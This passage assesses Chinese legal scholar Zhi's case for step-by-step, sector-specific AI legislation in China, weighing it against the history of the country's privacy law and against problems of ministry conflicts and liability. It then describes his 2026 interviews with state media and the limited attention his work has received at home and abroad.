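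The history of China's privacy law gives this reply some support. CASS scholars drafted a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the 2021 statute. Those who favor waiting can point to how outdated the draft became, but people in China also went sixteen years without the protection it was meant to provide.

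Some of the best evidence for Zhi's method comes from people who helped write the model law. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how local pilot projects in self-driving cars and AI in finance grew into national standards. Each is a single industry with established regulators, where one would expect the method to do well.

The reply is weaker for rules from different ministries, since no ministry can order another to give way. It does not work for liability, because only the legislature can supply the missing rule. Zhi's sequence would be easier to defend if he added something like Dai's second layer early on, to give someone the power to settle conflicts between the separate rules while China waited for the rest.

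### Press role and reception

Zhi's few known press appearances all date from summer 2026. He spoke to *Legal Daily* about AI legislation in an interview that China Daily also published in English, and he commented to CCTV News on the draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law. All three outlets belong to the state or the Party.

He mostly explains official policy and approves of it. In a July interview he presented the year's legislative plans as a sign of "high-quality" AI legislation, and he later told CCTV News that the definition of cyberviolence was clear and balanced. He also proposes changes. In the July interview he asked for two substantial ones: rules on training data and a higher legal rank for algorithm filing.

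His criticism is rarer and milder. The nearest example is his complaint, also in July, that there are too few rules on data, algorithms and computing power. He is not known to have criticised a particular rule or regulator. He has made so few appearances that this may reflect reporters' questions as much as his own views.

No scholar outside China is known to have used his work. This is weak evidence that none has, because he writes mostly in Chinese and citations of his work are hard to trace from abroad. In China, Wang Yi's survey of the debate cites Zhou Hui, Zhou Hanhua and Zhang Linghan but not Zhi, although Wang Yi and Zhi work at the same institute. The omission may be because the survey appeared in May 2026, two months before Zhi's interview, and Zhi's 2023 article was about content rather than an AI statute.

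Foreign readers have paid most attention to the two scholars' drafts, which American research centres published in English. Zhou Hui also speaks to the English-language press, and China Daily quoted him in January 2026 on AI in the next five-year plan. The approach Zhi defends is familiar abroad, but foreign accounts usually don't name him. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls it "small-incision" legislation and treats it as the defining feature of the Chinese system.
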